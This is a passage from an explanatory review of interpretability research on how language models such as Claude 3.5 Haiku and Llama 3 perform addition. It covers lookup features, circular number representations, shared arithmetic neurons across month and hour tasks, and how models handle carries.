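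### From 36 and 59 to 95

At the tokens "36" and "59", the active features represent each number's exact value, last digit and approximate size. Attention carries this information to the "=" token, where most of the calculation takes place along separate pathways.

One pathway finds the last digit of the sum. The feature for a last digit of 9 activates a feature for "add a number ending in 9". That feature and the one for the last digit of 36 activate the lookup feature for 6+9, which in turn activates "the sum ends in 5". The same lookup feature would also activate for 16+89, or any other pair of numbers ending in 6 and 9. So Haiku has memorised the table of one-digit sums, as schoolchildren do.

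The size of the sum comes from features that are much less exact. "Add something near 57" feeds a lookup feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which feeds "the sum is near 92". An even rougher feature, for "near 40 plus near 50", supports the estimate. The numbers in these labels don't add up because each is only the approximate centre of the range its feature responds to.

The results then meet in a feature for sums whose last two digits are 95, and the model writes "95". The estimate doesn't need to be precise for this to work. Among the numbers ending in 5, the closest to 92 is 95, only 3 away, while 85 is 7 away and 105 is 13 away. An estimate less than 5 away from the true sum is always enough to pick the right number with a given last digit. Nor does this route need a separate step for carrying the 1 from 6+9, since the estimate of the size already includes it. (Asked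 how it got 95, Haiku describes the school method with its carried 1, which a later section takes up.)

The lookup features have a mathematical reason to exist. If a feature's input is a sum of one part that depends on *a* and another that depends on *b*, then

$$f(1,4)+f(2,3)=f(1,3)+f(2,4)$$

because both sides contain the same four parts. A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to exceed its threshold on 1+4 and on 2+3. At least one of the inputs on the right would then also exceed it, so the feature would be active for 1+3 or 2+4 as well, which would be wrong. No feature can therefore recognise a sum directly from separate information about the two numbers, and at least one step has to come in between. Ameisen and colleagues call this the parallelogram constraint.

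The constraint may also explain the add-function features. The lookup feature responds to both 6+9 and 9+6, so if it received only separate information about each number, it would also have to respond to 6+6 or 9+9. A feature that first detects a 9 at the end of either number avoids this problem.

### Interfering with each pathway

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph on Haiku itself. They set the contribution of one group of features at a time to a negative multiple of its normal value and recorded the effect on later features and on the answer. Setting the contribution to zero often has too little effect, probably because the features capture only part of the mechanism.

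| Suppressed group | Effect on later features | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 36 ends in 6 | Last-digit pathway falls, size pathway mostly intact | 98 |
| 59 ends in 9 | Last-digit pathway falls, size pathway mostly intact | 91 |
| Approximate size of either number | Size pathway falls, last-digit pathway intact | Less support for 95 |
| Lookup feature for 6+9 | Features for sums ending in 5 and 95 fall | Spread over a range of about five numbers |
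| Sum ends in 95 | | Spread over a wider band |

The results support the division into two pathways. The answer stays in the nineties even when the last digit is lost, and suppressing the 6+9 feature makes the answer about as uncertain as we would expect from a rough estimate alone.

The 98 is weak evidence that the model used the remaining 9 twice, even though 9+9 also ends in 8. By that logic, suppressing the 9 should give 92, because 6+6 ends in 2, but it gave 91. Ameisen and colleagues also warn against such "numerology".

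Part of the agreement also comes from the design of the test. With attention frozen, suppressing a feature almost has to lower the features it feeds directly, because the graph's weights are the model's own. The drop in the 6+9 feature after suppressing "ends in 6" is therefore weak evidence. The effects further along, especially on the answer, are much stronger evidence, because other parts of Haiku could have compensated for the change but didn't.

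### Beyond one sum

The graph for 36+59 is a record of one calculation. Another sum has its own graph, and nothing in a single graph shows that the two follow a common method. Ameisen and colleagues therefore also looked at weights between features that are the same for every prompt. For a source *s* and a target *t*, they calculated

$$V_{st}=\Big\langle \sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1}W_{\rm dec}^{s,\ell},\;W_{\rm enc}^{t}\Big\rangle$$

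which measures how far the vectors that *s* adds to the residual stream point in the direction that *t* reads.

These global weights are hard to use across all features. Millions of features share one residual stream, so two that are never active together can still have a large weight between them by accident. For addition, the researchers kept only features that were active on at least ten of the 10,000 sums, and most of the remaining connections made sense.

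The steps for 36+59 are part of a larger network. The feature "add a number ending in 9" also feeds the lookup features for 9+9 and 0+9. "The sum ends in 5" receives input from several lookup features, including those for 6+9 and 7+8. The 6+9 feature also feeds features for sums ending in 15, 25 and so on, which presumably become active when the estimated size fits. The researchers also published a map of 2,931 features that are prominent in addition in an 18-layer research model, which gets 98.6% of the sums right. These features are of the same kinds as Haiku's but less precise.

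The global weights leave out information that passes through attention, so they mainly describe what happens at "=" once the information about both numbers has arrived. Within that limit, they are the best evidence that Haiku has a general method for two-digit sums, not one specific to 36+59. The same lookup features are active on citations and tables, which the next section covers, and similar features supply intermediate results in expressions such as (4+5)*3.

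### The same calculation in different units

There are now three accounts of how a language model adds two-digit numbers, each based mainly on a different model:

| | Heuristic neurons | Clock account | Lookup features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main model | Llama 3 8B | GPT-J | Claude 3.5 Haiku |
| Unit | Single MLP neurons | A line and circles in the residual stream | Features of a transcoder |
| Last digit | Neurons for remainders and digit patterns | Circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 | Features for pairs of last digits |
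| Size | Neurons for ranges | The line and the circle with period 100 | Features for approximate sums |
| How the two numbers combine | Not explained | By adding angles, though no one has isolated the operation | By memorised pairs |

*Addition in Four Movements* (2025), a study of Llama 3 8B, treats the Clock account and the bag of heuristics as opposing accounts. Ameisen and colleagues see much less opposition. Their add-function features correspond to Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics about one input, and their sum features to the heuristics about the result. The lookup features connect the two, and may supply the combined information about both numbers that Nikankin and colleagues' result neurons need. Ameisen and colleagues therefore describe a "graph of heuristics" instead of a bag.

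The overlap with the Clock account is less obvious, because a circle doesn't look like a list of digits. But a few waves are enough to pick out one last digit. Take

$$g(n)=2\cos\frac{2\pi(n-5)}{10}+2\cos\frac{2\pi(n-5)}{5}+\cos\frac{2\pi(n-5)}{2}$$

which uses only the three short periods that Kantamneni and Tegmark found in GPT-J. For numbers ending in 5 it equals 5. For those ending in 4 or 6 it is 1.24, and for all others it is zero or less. A neuron that received this input and had a threshold of 2 would be active exactly when the number ends in 5. One researcher could call it a heuristic for the last digit and another a sum of Fourier features, and both would be right.

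Ameisen and colleagues similarly observe that some of the important features they found have operand plots like those of the GPT-J neurons that Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted with waves. They also say that the two pathways in Haiku look like high-precision and low-precision versions of the Clock method.

### Where the accounts conflict

Some of Haiku's features don't fit the circles. One promotes numbers that start with 9 (9, 90 to 99 and 900 to 999), and another mainly promotes numbers that start with 95. The gaps between such groups grow as the numbers get larger, while a wave repeats at a fixed interval. Enough waves can reproduce any pattern over a thousand numbers, but the four periods of the helix can't reproduce this pattern.

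These features may not matter much for addition. Ameisen and colleagues count them among the important ones when they discuss the Clock account, but elsewhere they write that features for digit patterns have little influence on the answer. For sums below 100, "starts with 9" is also nearly the same as "between 90 and 99", which a slow wave can approximate. The features show that the helix doesn't fully describe how Haiku represents numbers, as Kantamneni and Tegmark already accept for GPT-J, but they don't show that Haiku adds without circles.

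The more serious conflict is over how the network combines the two numbers. If it adds angles, it applies one rule to every pair of digits, whereas a lookup table needs a separate entry for each pair, or 55 entries if 6+9 and 9+6 share one. The transcoder found table entries, but it may have been unable to find anything else. It is trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs with few active features, and that goal doesn't require it to preserve the arrangement of numbers on a circle.

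*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) shows how a transcoder can go wrong in this way. Olah trained transcoders to imitate a simple network that computes absolute values. When one input made up 5% of the training data, the transcoder developed a feature that recognised that input and produced its answer, although the network treated that input like any other. This happened because the input was repeated and training rewarded the transcoder for having few active features. Olah doesn't discuss addition, but both conditions probably hold there too, since the same pairs of digits recur constantly in text.

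Lindsey, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic later called the lookup account "accurate in some sense" but wrote in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms* that it "misses key structure in the model". They propose replacing MLPs with a set of linear transformations, only a few of which are active at a time. When numbers are represented as points on a circle, adding 9 turns every point by the same angle, so a single transformation could handle all of them, while a lookup table needs ten entries. In tests on the middle layer of Haiku, their smallest version approximated the MLP better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. These tests used general text, so they support the criticism of transcoders more than any particular account of addition.

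Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations reached a similar view in a joint review introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. Their example is addition, where transcoders can "shatter" a geometric structure into separate features. The order of the steps may also be unreliable. In a toy model built from true-or-false values, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) found that these transcoders can rewrite a chain of several steps as a sum of single steps.

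One way around the problem is to trace the model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons were harder to interpret than transcoder features and produced worse graphs. But *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model's computations can be described as sparsely with MLP neurons as with the features of sparse autoencoders, a related kind of imitation network. If groups of real neurons responded to 6+9 and not to 7+8, the lookup table would be more than a product of the transcoder.

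### An experiment to separate them

The interventions on 36+59 can't show whether the model uses a table or adds angles. Under both accounts, the last digit can be wrong while the size is right, or the reverse, since the Clock account also keeps them on different circles. Suppressing the 6+9 feature doesn't distinguish the accounts either, because that feature is active only on sums with those endings, and suppressing it affects only those sums whatever the underlying method.

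A better test would use inputs on which the two methods give different results. Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula for the helix also accepts values such as 36.3 that have no token. A researcher could replace the vector at "36" with the formula's vector for 36.1, 36.2 and so on up to 37, and measure which number the helix at "=" fits best. If the model adds angles, the result should move steadily from 95 to 96. If it uses a table, the result should stay near 95 while the entry for 6+9 is active, then jump to 96 when the entry for 7+9 becomes active instead.

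A steady movement wouldn't rule out every kind of table, because overlapping entries could blend into one another. In the small networks Yip and colleagues studied, no single neuron doubled an angle, but many neurons with overlapping ranges doubled it together. If a language model works like this, "table" and "rotation" describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail.

Leaving certain sums out of the training data would show more clearly whether a model uses a lookup table or a general rule. Suppose a model never saw a number ending in 6 added to one ending in 9. A lookup table would lack that entry, but a model that adds angles should still get the last digit right, just as Nanda and colleagues' network solved the 70% of sums it hadn't seen. Removing all such sums from ordinary text would be difficult because they also occur in dates, prices and tables. Training only on artificial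 sums would be easier, but Zhou and colleagues' results with GPT-2 XL suggest that such a model might learn a different method from one trained on text.

Either test should compare all three accounts in the same model. Haiku's weights are not public, but Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduces open-source software that produces attribution graphs for open models, including Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. In one of these models, researchers can fit a helix, classify the neurons and trace the features on the same 10,000 sums.

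## Testing whether one addition mechanism serves many tasks

Most of the experiments described so far used bare sums such as "36+59=", which are rare in ordinary use. Models more often have to add while working out a date, a bill or the next entry in a table, and they might do that differently. The explanations in the previous sections extend to these tasks only if the same components do the adding; otherwise, they cover only an unusual kind of prompt.

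### A sum inside a citation

Researchers at Anthropic noticed signs of reuse when they read ordinary text that activated Claude 3.5 Haiku's addition features. The lookup feature for 6+9, which helps calculate 36+59, was active in many passages without a plus sign. One was a table of astronomical measurements that each lasted 38 or 39 minutes. The latest had started at minute 6, so the model predicted that it would end at minute 45.

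Another was a list of scientific references that stopped after volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so a volume's year is its number plus 1959, which gives 1995 for volume 36. The attribution graph for this prediction contains five features that also appear in plain sums. They combine with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0.

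To test the graph, the researchers replaced the 6+9 feature with the one for 9+9, and the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. This is better evidence than the suppression experiments on 36+59, because the lookup account implies a particular digit and that digit appeared. But the test used only one citation, and the graph doesn't show how Haiku recognises that a citation calls for addition or how it identifies the numbers to add.

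The model can also use the result of an addition in different ways. In "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 push the output towards 9, which would be wrong. When other features indicate that a multiplication follows, the same 4 + 5 features also feed the components that produce 27.

*A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) found similar reuse in Llama 3.1 70B. Three attention heads in layer 18 track how many words remain when the model has to write a sentence of a given length. The researchers then searched unlabelled text for other places where these heads were active, a method that can reveal uses nobody thought to test. The heads were also active in predicting the end of tweets quoted in news articles and in aligning tables made of text characters.

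### Six months after August

The most detailed study of reuse is *Arithmetic in the Wild*, which Feucht, Haklay and colleagues published in May 2026. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and plain sums of numbers from 1 to 100.

Earlier research had found that language models represent the months on a circle, in calendar order. The model could therefore get from August to February by moving six months, or half a turn, around the circle, without adding numbers. Small networks trained on modular addition work in much this way, so there was good reason to expect the model to do the same here.

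The model's errors are the first sign that it does something else. If August counts as 8, the sum for this question is 14. Llama correctly answered all the month questions with a sum of 12 or less, 68.1% of those with a sum from 13 to 24, and 30.8% of those with a higher sum. On a circle, going from November to March is the same rotation as going from January to May, so passing December shouldn't make a question harder.

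Feucht and colleagues propose that, to find the month six months after August, Llama converts August to 8, computes 8+6=14 as it would in any other sum, and then converts 14 to February.

### Testing an algorithm by swapping its variables

They tested this proposal with causal abstraction, a framework for checking whether a simple algorithm describes what a network does. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the framework with a network that adds three numbers. The hypothesis is that the network adds the first two, keeps the result at some location *L*, and then adds the third. Given 1, 2 and 3, the network answers 6. A researcher can run it on 4, 5 and 6, copy the values at *L* into the run on 1, 2 and 3, and let that run continue. If *L* holds the sum of the first two numbers, the answer should become 4+5+3, or 12.

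Such a swap is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching in which the algorithm predicts the exact answer after each swap, often one that neither prompt would normally produce. If the predictions hold for every variable and every pair of inputs, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, which a probe alone can't establish.

In practice the predictions hold only for some share of the pairs. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses this share, the interchange intervention accuracy, to measure how closely an algorithm approximates a network. (The map that links network to algorithm may also be too entangled to explain much, as *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) notes; a later section returns to this.)

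A variable such as "the starting month" has no neurons to itself, so researchers have to find out where in the vector it lies. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), does this by training. It looks for a few directions in the residual stream along which a swap has the predicted effect:

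$$h = h_o + R\,(R^{T}h_c - R^{T}h_o)$$

Here *h<sub>o</sub>* is the vector from the original prompt, *h<sub>c</sub>* is the vector from the second prompt, and the columns of *R* are the directions. The formula replaces the values of *h<sub>o</sub>* along those directions with those of *h<sub>c</sub>* and keeps the rest of *h<sub>o</sub>* unchanged. Training adjusts *R* but not the language model.

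Suppose the original question is "two months after April", whose answer is June, and the second is "six months after October", whose answer is April. Swapping in only the second question's starting month should give December, two months after October. Swapping in only its number of months should give October, six months after April. Swapping in its answer should give April.

Feucht and colleagues trained a separate set of directions for each variable and each task, using questions that Llama answers correctly. The largest sets had 16 directions, out of the vector's 4,096 dimensions. The table shows how often the swaps gave the predicted answer on new pairs, at the last token position in layer 18 (counting from 0):

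| Task | Starting point, before the MLP | Amount added, before the MLP | Answer, after the MLP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 93.4% | 97.5% | 85.2% |
| Weekdays | 98.7% | 98.5% | 98.3% |
| Hours | 94.0% | 95.6% | 94.3% |
| Plain sums | 61.7% | 63.8% | 96.6% |

Just after the MLP in layer 18, swapping the starting month works about 80 percentage points less often. So for months, weekdays and hours, the two inputs are still separate when they reach this MLP, and their combination is present after it. Plain sums fit this pattern less well, because the two numbers are already hard to separate before the MLP.

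The circle of months doesn't appear where this calculation happens. Probes detected it at the starting month's token in every layer. At the last position, they couldn't reliably detect it for the answer until layers 22 to 25, well after the answer had begun to emerge.

### Moving a sum from one task to another

These results show that all four tasks use the same layer, but not that they use the same numbers. To test whether they do, Feucht and colleagues copied values from one task to another, using the answer directions for both tasks together.

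In one test, Llama's internal values from the prompt "6+8=" were copied into its processing of month questions. If Llama answers these questions by first computing an ordinary sum and then converting it to a month, the copied 14 should make it answer February, whatever the question was. It did so about as often as it answers month questions correctly without any intervention. Across the three calendar and clock tasks, the success rate at layer 18 was at least 40%.

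They also copied values in the other direction, from "six months after August" into an unrelated sum. If the model finds the month by adding 8 and 6, it should now answer 14. It gave the predicted number in over 60% of cases and never answered with a month. That figure includes answers exactly 100 too high, such as 114, which may occur because month questions never involve the hundreds digit. Questions whose sums are 3 and 15 both have the answer March, but copying their values into a sum produced different numbers. A calculation on a circle of twelve months would have given the same value for both.

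Feucht and colleagues never trained the directions on swaps between tasks. The success of those swaps is therefore much stronger evidence of a shared representation than success within one task, which would be easy to get by training directions until the swap works.

The same experiment shows where many of Llama's mistakes arise. Asked for the month twenty months after October, Llama gives a wrong answer, but the values it passes on can still represent 30, the correct sum. Among month questions that it answered wrongly, the correct sum appeared in 63% of interventions. In those cases the addition had succeeded and the conversion to a month had failed. (What this implies about whether the model knows the answer is a matter for a later section.)

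The results for weekdays are less clear. When Feucht and colleagues copied values from weekday questions into sums, the answers were consistently 4 too high, as if Monday were numbered 5 instead of 1. But when they set the sum directly, as described below, the results best fit a numbering with Saturday as 0, which would make Monday 2. They suspect that weekdays lack a standard numbering in text, and they don't claim to understand the one Llama uses.

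### Twenty-eight neurons

Feucht and colleagues then looked for the neurons that write the sum. For each neuron in the MLP of layer 18, they measured how much of its output vector lies within the answer directions for plain sums. Only 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, scored above 0.4, a threshold they chose by eye. Using the same threshold, they found 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours, and all but one of these were among the 28.

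They tested the set by setting the 28 neurons to zero, and then by keeping them and setting every other neuron in that MLP to zero. The rest of the network stayed intact. The calendar and clock rows cover questions that add at most one full cycle:

| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 kept in the layer | The 28 removed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sums | 95% | 86% | 24% | 0.5% |
| Months | 81% | 78% | 37% | 8% |
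| Weekdays | 92% | 90% | 41% | 14% |
| Hours | 93% | 81% | 51% | 4% |

The neurons matter in all four tasks, and when the question is worded differently, such as one about the month a baby is due. But Llama still answers half of the hour questions correctly without them, so other components must contribute. When only the 28 neurons are kept, most errors come from sums of two large numbers, which suggests that the threshold excluded some neurons that help with size.

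The multiplication inside Llama's neurons suits them to combining two numbers. One factor comes from a neuron's gate weights *g* and the other from its up weights *u*:

$$n(h) = \mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot h)\,(u\cdot h)\,d$$

The neuron adds the vector *d* to the residual stream. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero.

On hour questions, 17 of the 28 neurons use one set of weights mainly for the starting hour and the other mainly for the number of hours to add. In one of these neurons, the gate responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, such as 15:00, and the up weights respond when the number to add has a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, such as 6 or 11. The product of the gate and up values is large when both conditions hold, which means the sum of the hours also has a remainder of 1 when divided by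 5.

These neurons directly compute the kind of product that the Clock algorithm needs and that Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate in GPT-J. The finding is less clear for plain sums, where all 28 neurons receive both numbers through both sets of weights.

The neurons fall into six groups, which respond in cycles of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each group also writes to a circle with the same period, and nothing has to be carried from one circle to another. For "four hours after 18:00", the sum is 22. The outputs of the period 5 neurons, added as vectors, point roughly to the position for remainder 2 on their circle. The period 10 neurons likewise indicate a last digit of 2, and the period 2 neurons indicate an even number.

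The group for even and odd numbers has two neurons. When Feucht and colleagues removed only those two, probability moved from the right answer to the neighbouring numbers, as expected if the longer periods give a slightly imprecise position.

The group with period 5 has six neurons, but there are 25 possible pairs of remainders on division by 5. Unless the threshold missed many neurons, Llama can't be using a separate neuron for each pair in this layer. That looks less like the lookup table in Haiku and more like the overlapping neurons in the small networks. But Llama and Haiku may differ, and no one has run the same analysis on both.

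### Steering, and the missing last step

Feucht and colleagues also set the sum directly. They trained probes on plain sums to read the circles, then used the probes' directions to write a new number into the model's activations as it answered questions about months, weekdays and hours. For "four months after March", the sum is 7, so writing 6 should change the answer from July to June. On average, the model's answers followed the number they wrote.

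To get this result, the researchers had to enlarge the circles to ten times their natural size. The method worked for most target numbers on "seven months after January" but largely failed on "three months after January". Vectors enlarged this much may lie far outside what the network normally produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) deals with this general problem with interventions. The steering therefore shows that the circles can control the answer, but not that they do so alone at their natural size. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a plain-language account from the company where many of the researchers work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete" for this reason.

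Feucht and colleagues observed that later layers convert 14 to February, but did not study how. They also tested only questions that move forward in time, so it is unknown whether "four months before July" uses the same neurons.

Goodfire suggests that a model reuses its adding components because it has a limited number of weights for new abilities. Exoo, Bietti and Sous trained a small transformer that may show how this reuse could develop. They found that it first learned to add numbers given directly and only later learned to look up the values of letters. By then it had a working adder, so it only had to learn to supply the inputs.

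### A different picture in Qwen

It is uncertain whether other language models share neurons to the same extent. Desai and Pendharkar (2026), in *Artificial Unintelligence?*, searched Qwen2.5-7B for the neurons behind seven cyclic tasks, including months, weekdays, musical notes and letters of the alphabet. The questions involved moving one or two steps in either direction. The sets of neurons for different tasks overlapped little, with a median of 12% of the neurons in either set.

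They then disabled the neurons for one task, such as weekdays, while the model answered a question from another, such as months. This reduced the lead of the right answer over the best wrong one. Next they filled those neurons with values from a weekday question and measured how much of the lead came back:

$$R = \frac{M_{\rm patched}-M_{\rm disabled}}{M_{\rm full}-M_{\rm disabled}}$$

Here *M* is the lead. Averaged over all pairs of tasks, *R* was 0.65 higher when the two questions, such as one about weekdays and one about months, involved the same move than when they involved different moves. So values from one task can be used in another, even though the search selected mostly different neurons for each task.

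The low overlap doesn't prove that Qwen has a separate adder for each task. If several small sets of neurons are sufficient, the search can choose a different one each time, and only three of the seven sets it found still met the standard for sufficiency on new prompts. A model may also move one or two steps by recalling the order of the months instead of adding. Desai and Pendharkar ran the same tests on Llama 3.1 8B, but too few comparisons qualified to compare it with Qwen.

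### Training the circles directly

If Llama's mistakes come from inaccurate circles, correcting the circles should improve its answers. Todd, Haklay and colleagues tested this in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (November 2026), using month questions with sums up to 96. Llama 3.1 8B got 36.3% of them right. The researchers added a small set of weights to the model and trained only those, on questions with sums up to 24.

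In one version they trained the model in the ordinary way, by rewarding the right month, and accuracy rose to 71.9%. In the other they never scored its answers. They specified where each starting month and each number of months should lie on circles with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 in layer 18, and penalised the distance from those positions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\rm mean}=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v\in V}\frac{\lVert\hat\mu_v-\mu_v\rVert^2}{r_0^2}$$

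For each value *v*, the first *μ* is the average position in the model, the second is the ideal position on the circle, and *r*<sub>0</sub> adjusts for the circle's original size. A second term controls how widely the positions for individual questions scatter around the average. This training raised accuracy to 73.3%.

Ordinary training had also made the circles for the sum more regular, mainly those with base 10 periods. This supports the account in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, since training on the names of months could instead have strengthened a circle with period 12.

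Todd and colleagues copied the improved circles from the trained model into the original one and left everything else unchanged. Accuracy rose only from 36.3% to 37.3%, which complicates the explanation. Copying the same number of random directions did no better, but copying the 16 directions that training had changed most recovered most of the improvement.

Training on the circles therefore helped mainly by changing something other than the circles. This fits the earlier finding that when Llama names the wrong month, it often has the correct sum. More accurate inputs can't fix a later failure to convert that sum into a month. The training may also have improved the conversion, but Todd and colleagues did not identify what changed.

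### From symbols to words and code

Tasks with months and weekdays vary what the model adds. A problem's wording can also vary while its numbers stay the same, and models often do much worse with one wording than another. In July 2026, Naganna and colleagues tested whether the heuristic neurons that Nikankin's team had found on symbolic sums also produce the answers in word problems and Python code. They studied three Llama 3 models and identified the most important neurons from layer 16 onward separately for each format.

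The overlap between the three formats was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer, so the most important neurons are also the most widely shared. In Llama 3 8B, keeping about 100 to 500 neurons per layer and setting the other late neurons to their averages preserved nearly full performance on addition and subtraction in every format. Removing the shared neurons damaged performance quickly, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect. The tests left attention and the earlier layers intact, so they don't show whether the formats also share the components that extract the numbers from the text.

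Naganna and colleagues then took problems that the model solved in one format and failed in another. They copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one. Copying about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none.

They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than the use of a different one. The experiment supports only part of this. Many of these neurons directly promote the right answer, so copying their activity from a successful run largely copies the answer too. The result shows that the neurons can produce the answer in either format, but the original failure may have started earlier, for example because attention delivered the wrong numbers.

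The neurons' roles also vary somewhat between formats. For addition, 53.9% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same types of heuristic in all three formats, compared with 20% to 25% for the other operations. This measure is strict because a neuron can match several types, and one difference counts as a mismatch. By a more lenient measure, the average overlap between the types matched in two formats was 0.83 for addition.

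De Varda and colleagues found much less sharing when they replaced digits with number words, as in "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". The circuit for number words overlapped with the circuit for digits by 14.5% in English, 7.8% in Spanish and 6.9% in Italian. Median accuracy across 13 models also fell, from 87.4% with digits to 36.4% in English, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian.

The two studies conflict less than these figures suggest. Naganna and colleagues identified their neurons only on problems that the models solved, while de Varda and colleagues included the failures, which were the majority for number words. Across individual problems, de Varda and colleagues found that the circuit for digits was generally more involved when a model answered correctly. Where it was hardly involved, accuracy was close to zero, but strong involvement didn't guarantee a right answer. Models therefore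 seem to solve sums written in words largely when they use the same components as for digits, which they often fail to do.

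## Explaining carries, long numbers and multiplication

Most of the experiments so far used sums with short answers, often a single token. Longer sums bring a new problem because a model that writes from left to right must work out each carry before it writes the column the carry comes from.

### A first digit that depends on the last

In 147+256=403, the hundreds column gives 1+2=3, but the answer starts with 4 because the tens column carries a 1. The tens digits add up to 9, so they produce a carry only when they receive one from the units column, which happens here because 7+6=13. With 252 instead of 256, there would be no carries and the answer would be 399. A model therefore has to use the units column to write the first digit correctly.

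When you add two numbers, a column whose digits total 8 or less never produces a carry, and one whose digits total 10 or more always does. A column that totals 9 produces a carry only if it receives one. With random digits, 10% of columns total 9, and the other two cases make up 45% each. To find the carry into a column, you move right until you reach a column that doesn't total 9. One step is usually enough, but a run of columns that total 9 can extend the search across the whole number.

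A network with a fixed number of layers can still handle long carries by merging columns. Two neighbouring columns form a block that follows the same rules as a single column: the left column determines whether the block sends a carry, unless it totals 9, in which case the right column does. Merging blocks in pairs covers 16 columns in four rounds, and some computer chips add in a similar way. A transformer could in principle do the same, but training may not produce such a method.

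### Small networks trained on long sums

In 2023, Quirke and Barez examined a one-layer transformer trained only on multi-digit addition and divided its task into three basic functions. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, used a similar division for a one-layer network that adds five-digit numbers. One function adds the two digits in a column, another detects a carry from the column to the right, and the third detects a total of 9. Together they can produce an answer digit from three columns:

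$$A_i = \left(t_i + \left\lfloor\frac{t_{i-1} + \lfloor t_{i-2}/10\rfloor}{10}\right\rfloor\right) \bmod 10$$

Here *t* is a column's total without carries, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. In 147+256, the totals for the hundreds, tens and units are 3, 9 and 13. The inner bracket rounds 13/10 down to 1, the outer one gives (9+1)/10=1, and the hundreds digit is 3+1=4.

The network learned the units digit fastest because it never needs a carry. Its progress was most erratic on sums where a column both receives a carry and passes one on. This may be because each attention head concentrates on three adjacent columns, so a carry that travels further is out of its range.

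An ordinary test would barely reveal this limit, because fewer than 3% of random five-digit sums contain two adjacent columns that total 9 with another column to their right. A network that used exactly three columns would therefore get at least 97% of random sums right. Researchers have to choose the difficult sums deliberately to detect the limit.

### One-digit lookahead in pretrained models

*The Lookahead Limitation* proposes that pretrained models use an even simpler rule. While writing a digit, they take only the next column into account, and if that column totals 9, they guess whether there is a carry. The researchers tested this with five kinds of three-digit sums, 100 of each. The table shows how often three models that write one digit at a time got the first digit right:

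| Kind of sum | Example | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231+124=355 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Carry from the units only | 236+125=361 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| Carry from the tens only | 252+163=415 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens total 9, units send a carry | 246+155=401 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
| Tens total 9, units send none | 256+142=398 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

The models make most of their errors where the tens column totals 9, as the rule predicts, but they do much better on those sums than the rule would. The last two kinds differ only in the units column. A model that ignored this column would assume a carry equally often in both, so its two scores would add up to about 100%. The real scores add up to 148% for Mistral, 143% for Gemma 2 2B and 174% for Gemma 2 9B. The units column therefore influences the first digit, though not reliably.

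The paper also reports that while Gemma 2 9B and Mistral wrote the hundreds digit, a probe could recover the answer's units digit less than 24% of the time, with 10% expected by chance. This doesn't show that the models lacked information about the units. The units column affects the hundreds digit only through whether it produces a carry, and a model could represent that carry without representing the units digit.

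Adding more numbers makes the next column less informative about the carry, because carries can be larger. With *k* numbers (up to ten) and random digits, the next column does not determine the carry in (*k*−1)/10 of cases, which is 10% for two numbers and 30% for four. *The Lookahead Limitation* predicts that accuracy on the first digit falls from 97.4% for two numbers to 87.8% for four and 54% for eleven. These figures assume that all possible column totals are equally likely, although 9 is the most common total for two digits. With random digits, the rule would get only 95% right for two numbers, while Gemma 2 9B got 98.8%.

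On longer lists of numbers, the accuracy of Mistral and the Gemma models stays close to the predicted curve or below it. The paper calls this curve an upper bound, but it is one only for a model that guesses carries at random. With four random three-digit numbers, a model that knew only the tens column's total and always chose the most likely carry would get the carry into the hundreds right about 95% of the time. So the drop in accuracy with more numbers shows that the models handle carries badly, but not that they use this particular rule.

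Llama 3 writes three digits in one token, and the 8B version got at least 99% of all five kinds of sums right, so it handles carries within a token well. Carries are difficult again in six-digit sums, where the first of the two answer tokens depends on columns in the second. Llama 3 70B got the thousands digit right in 79% of sums without carries, 67% with a carry that started in the hundreds and 48% with one that started in the tens.

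### Where the carry comes from

An earlier section described groups of neurons in Llama 3 8B that each control one digit of the answer. *Modular Arithmetic* tested whether these neurons also pass on carries. While the model computed 347+231=578, the researchers replaced the activity of the units neurons with their activity from 347+415=762, where 7+5 produces a carry. The answer should change to 572 if these neurons supply only the digit, and to 582 if they also pass on the carry. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582. A similar swap of the tens neurons favoured 528 over 628. Llama therefore seems to determine carries with other components.

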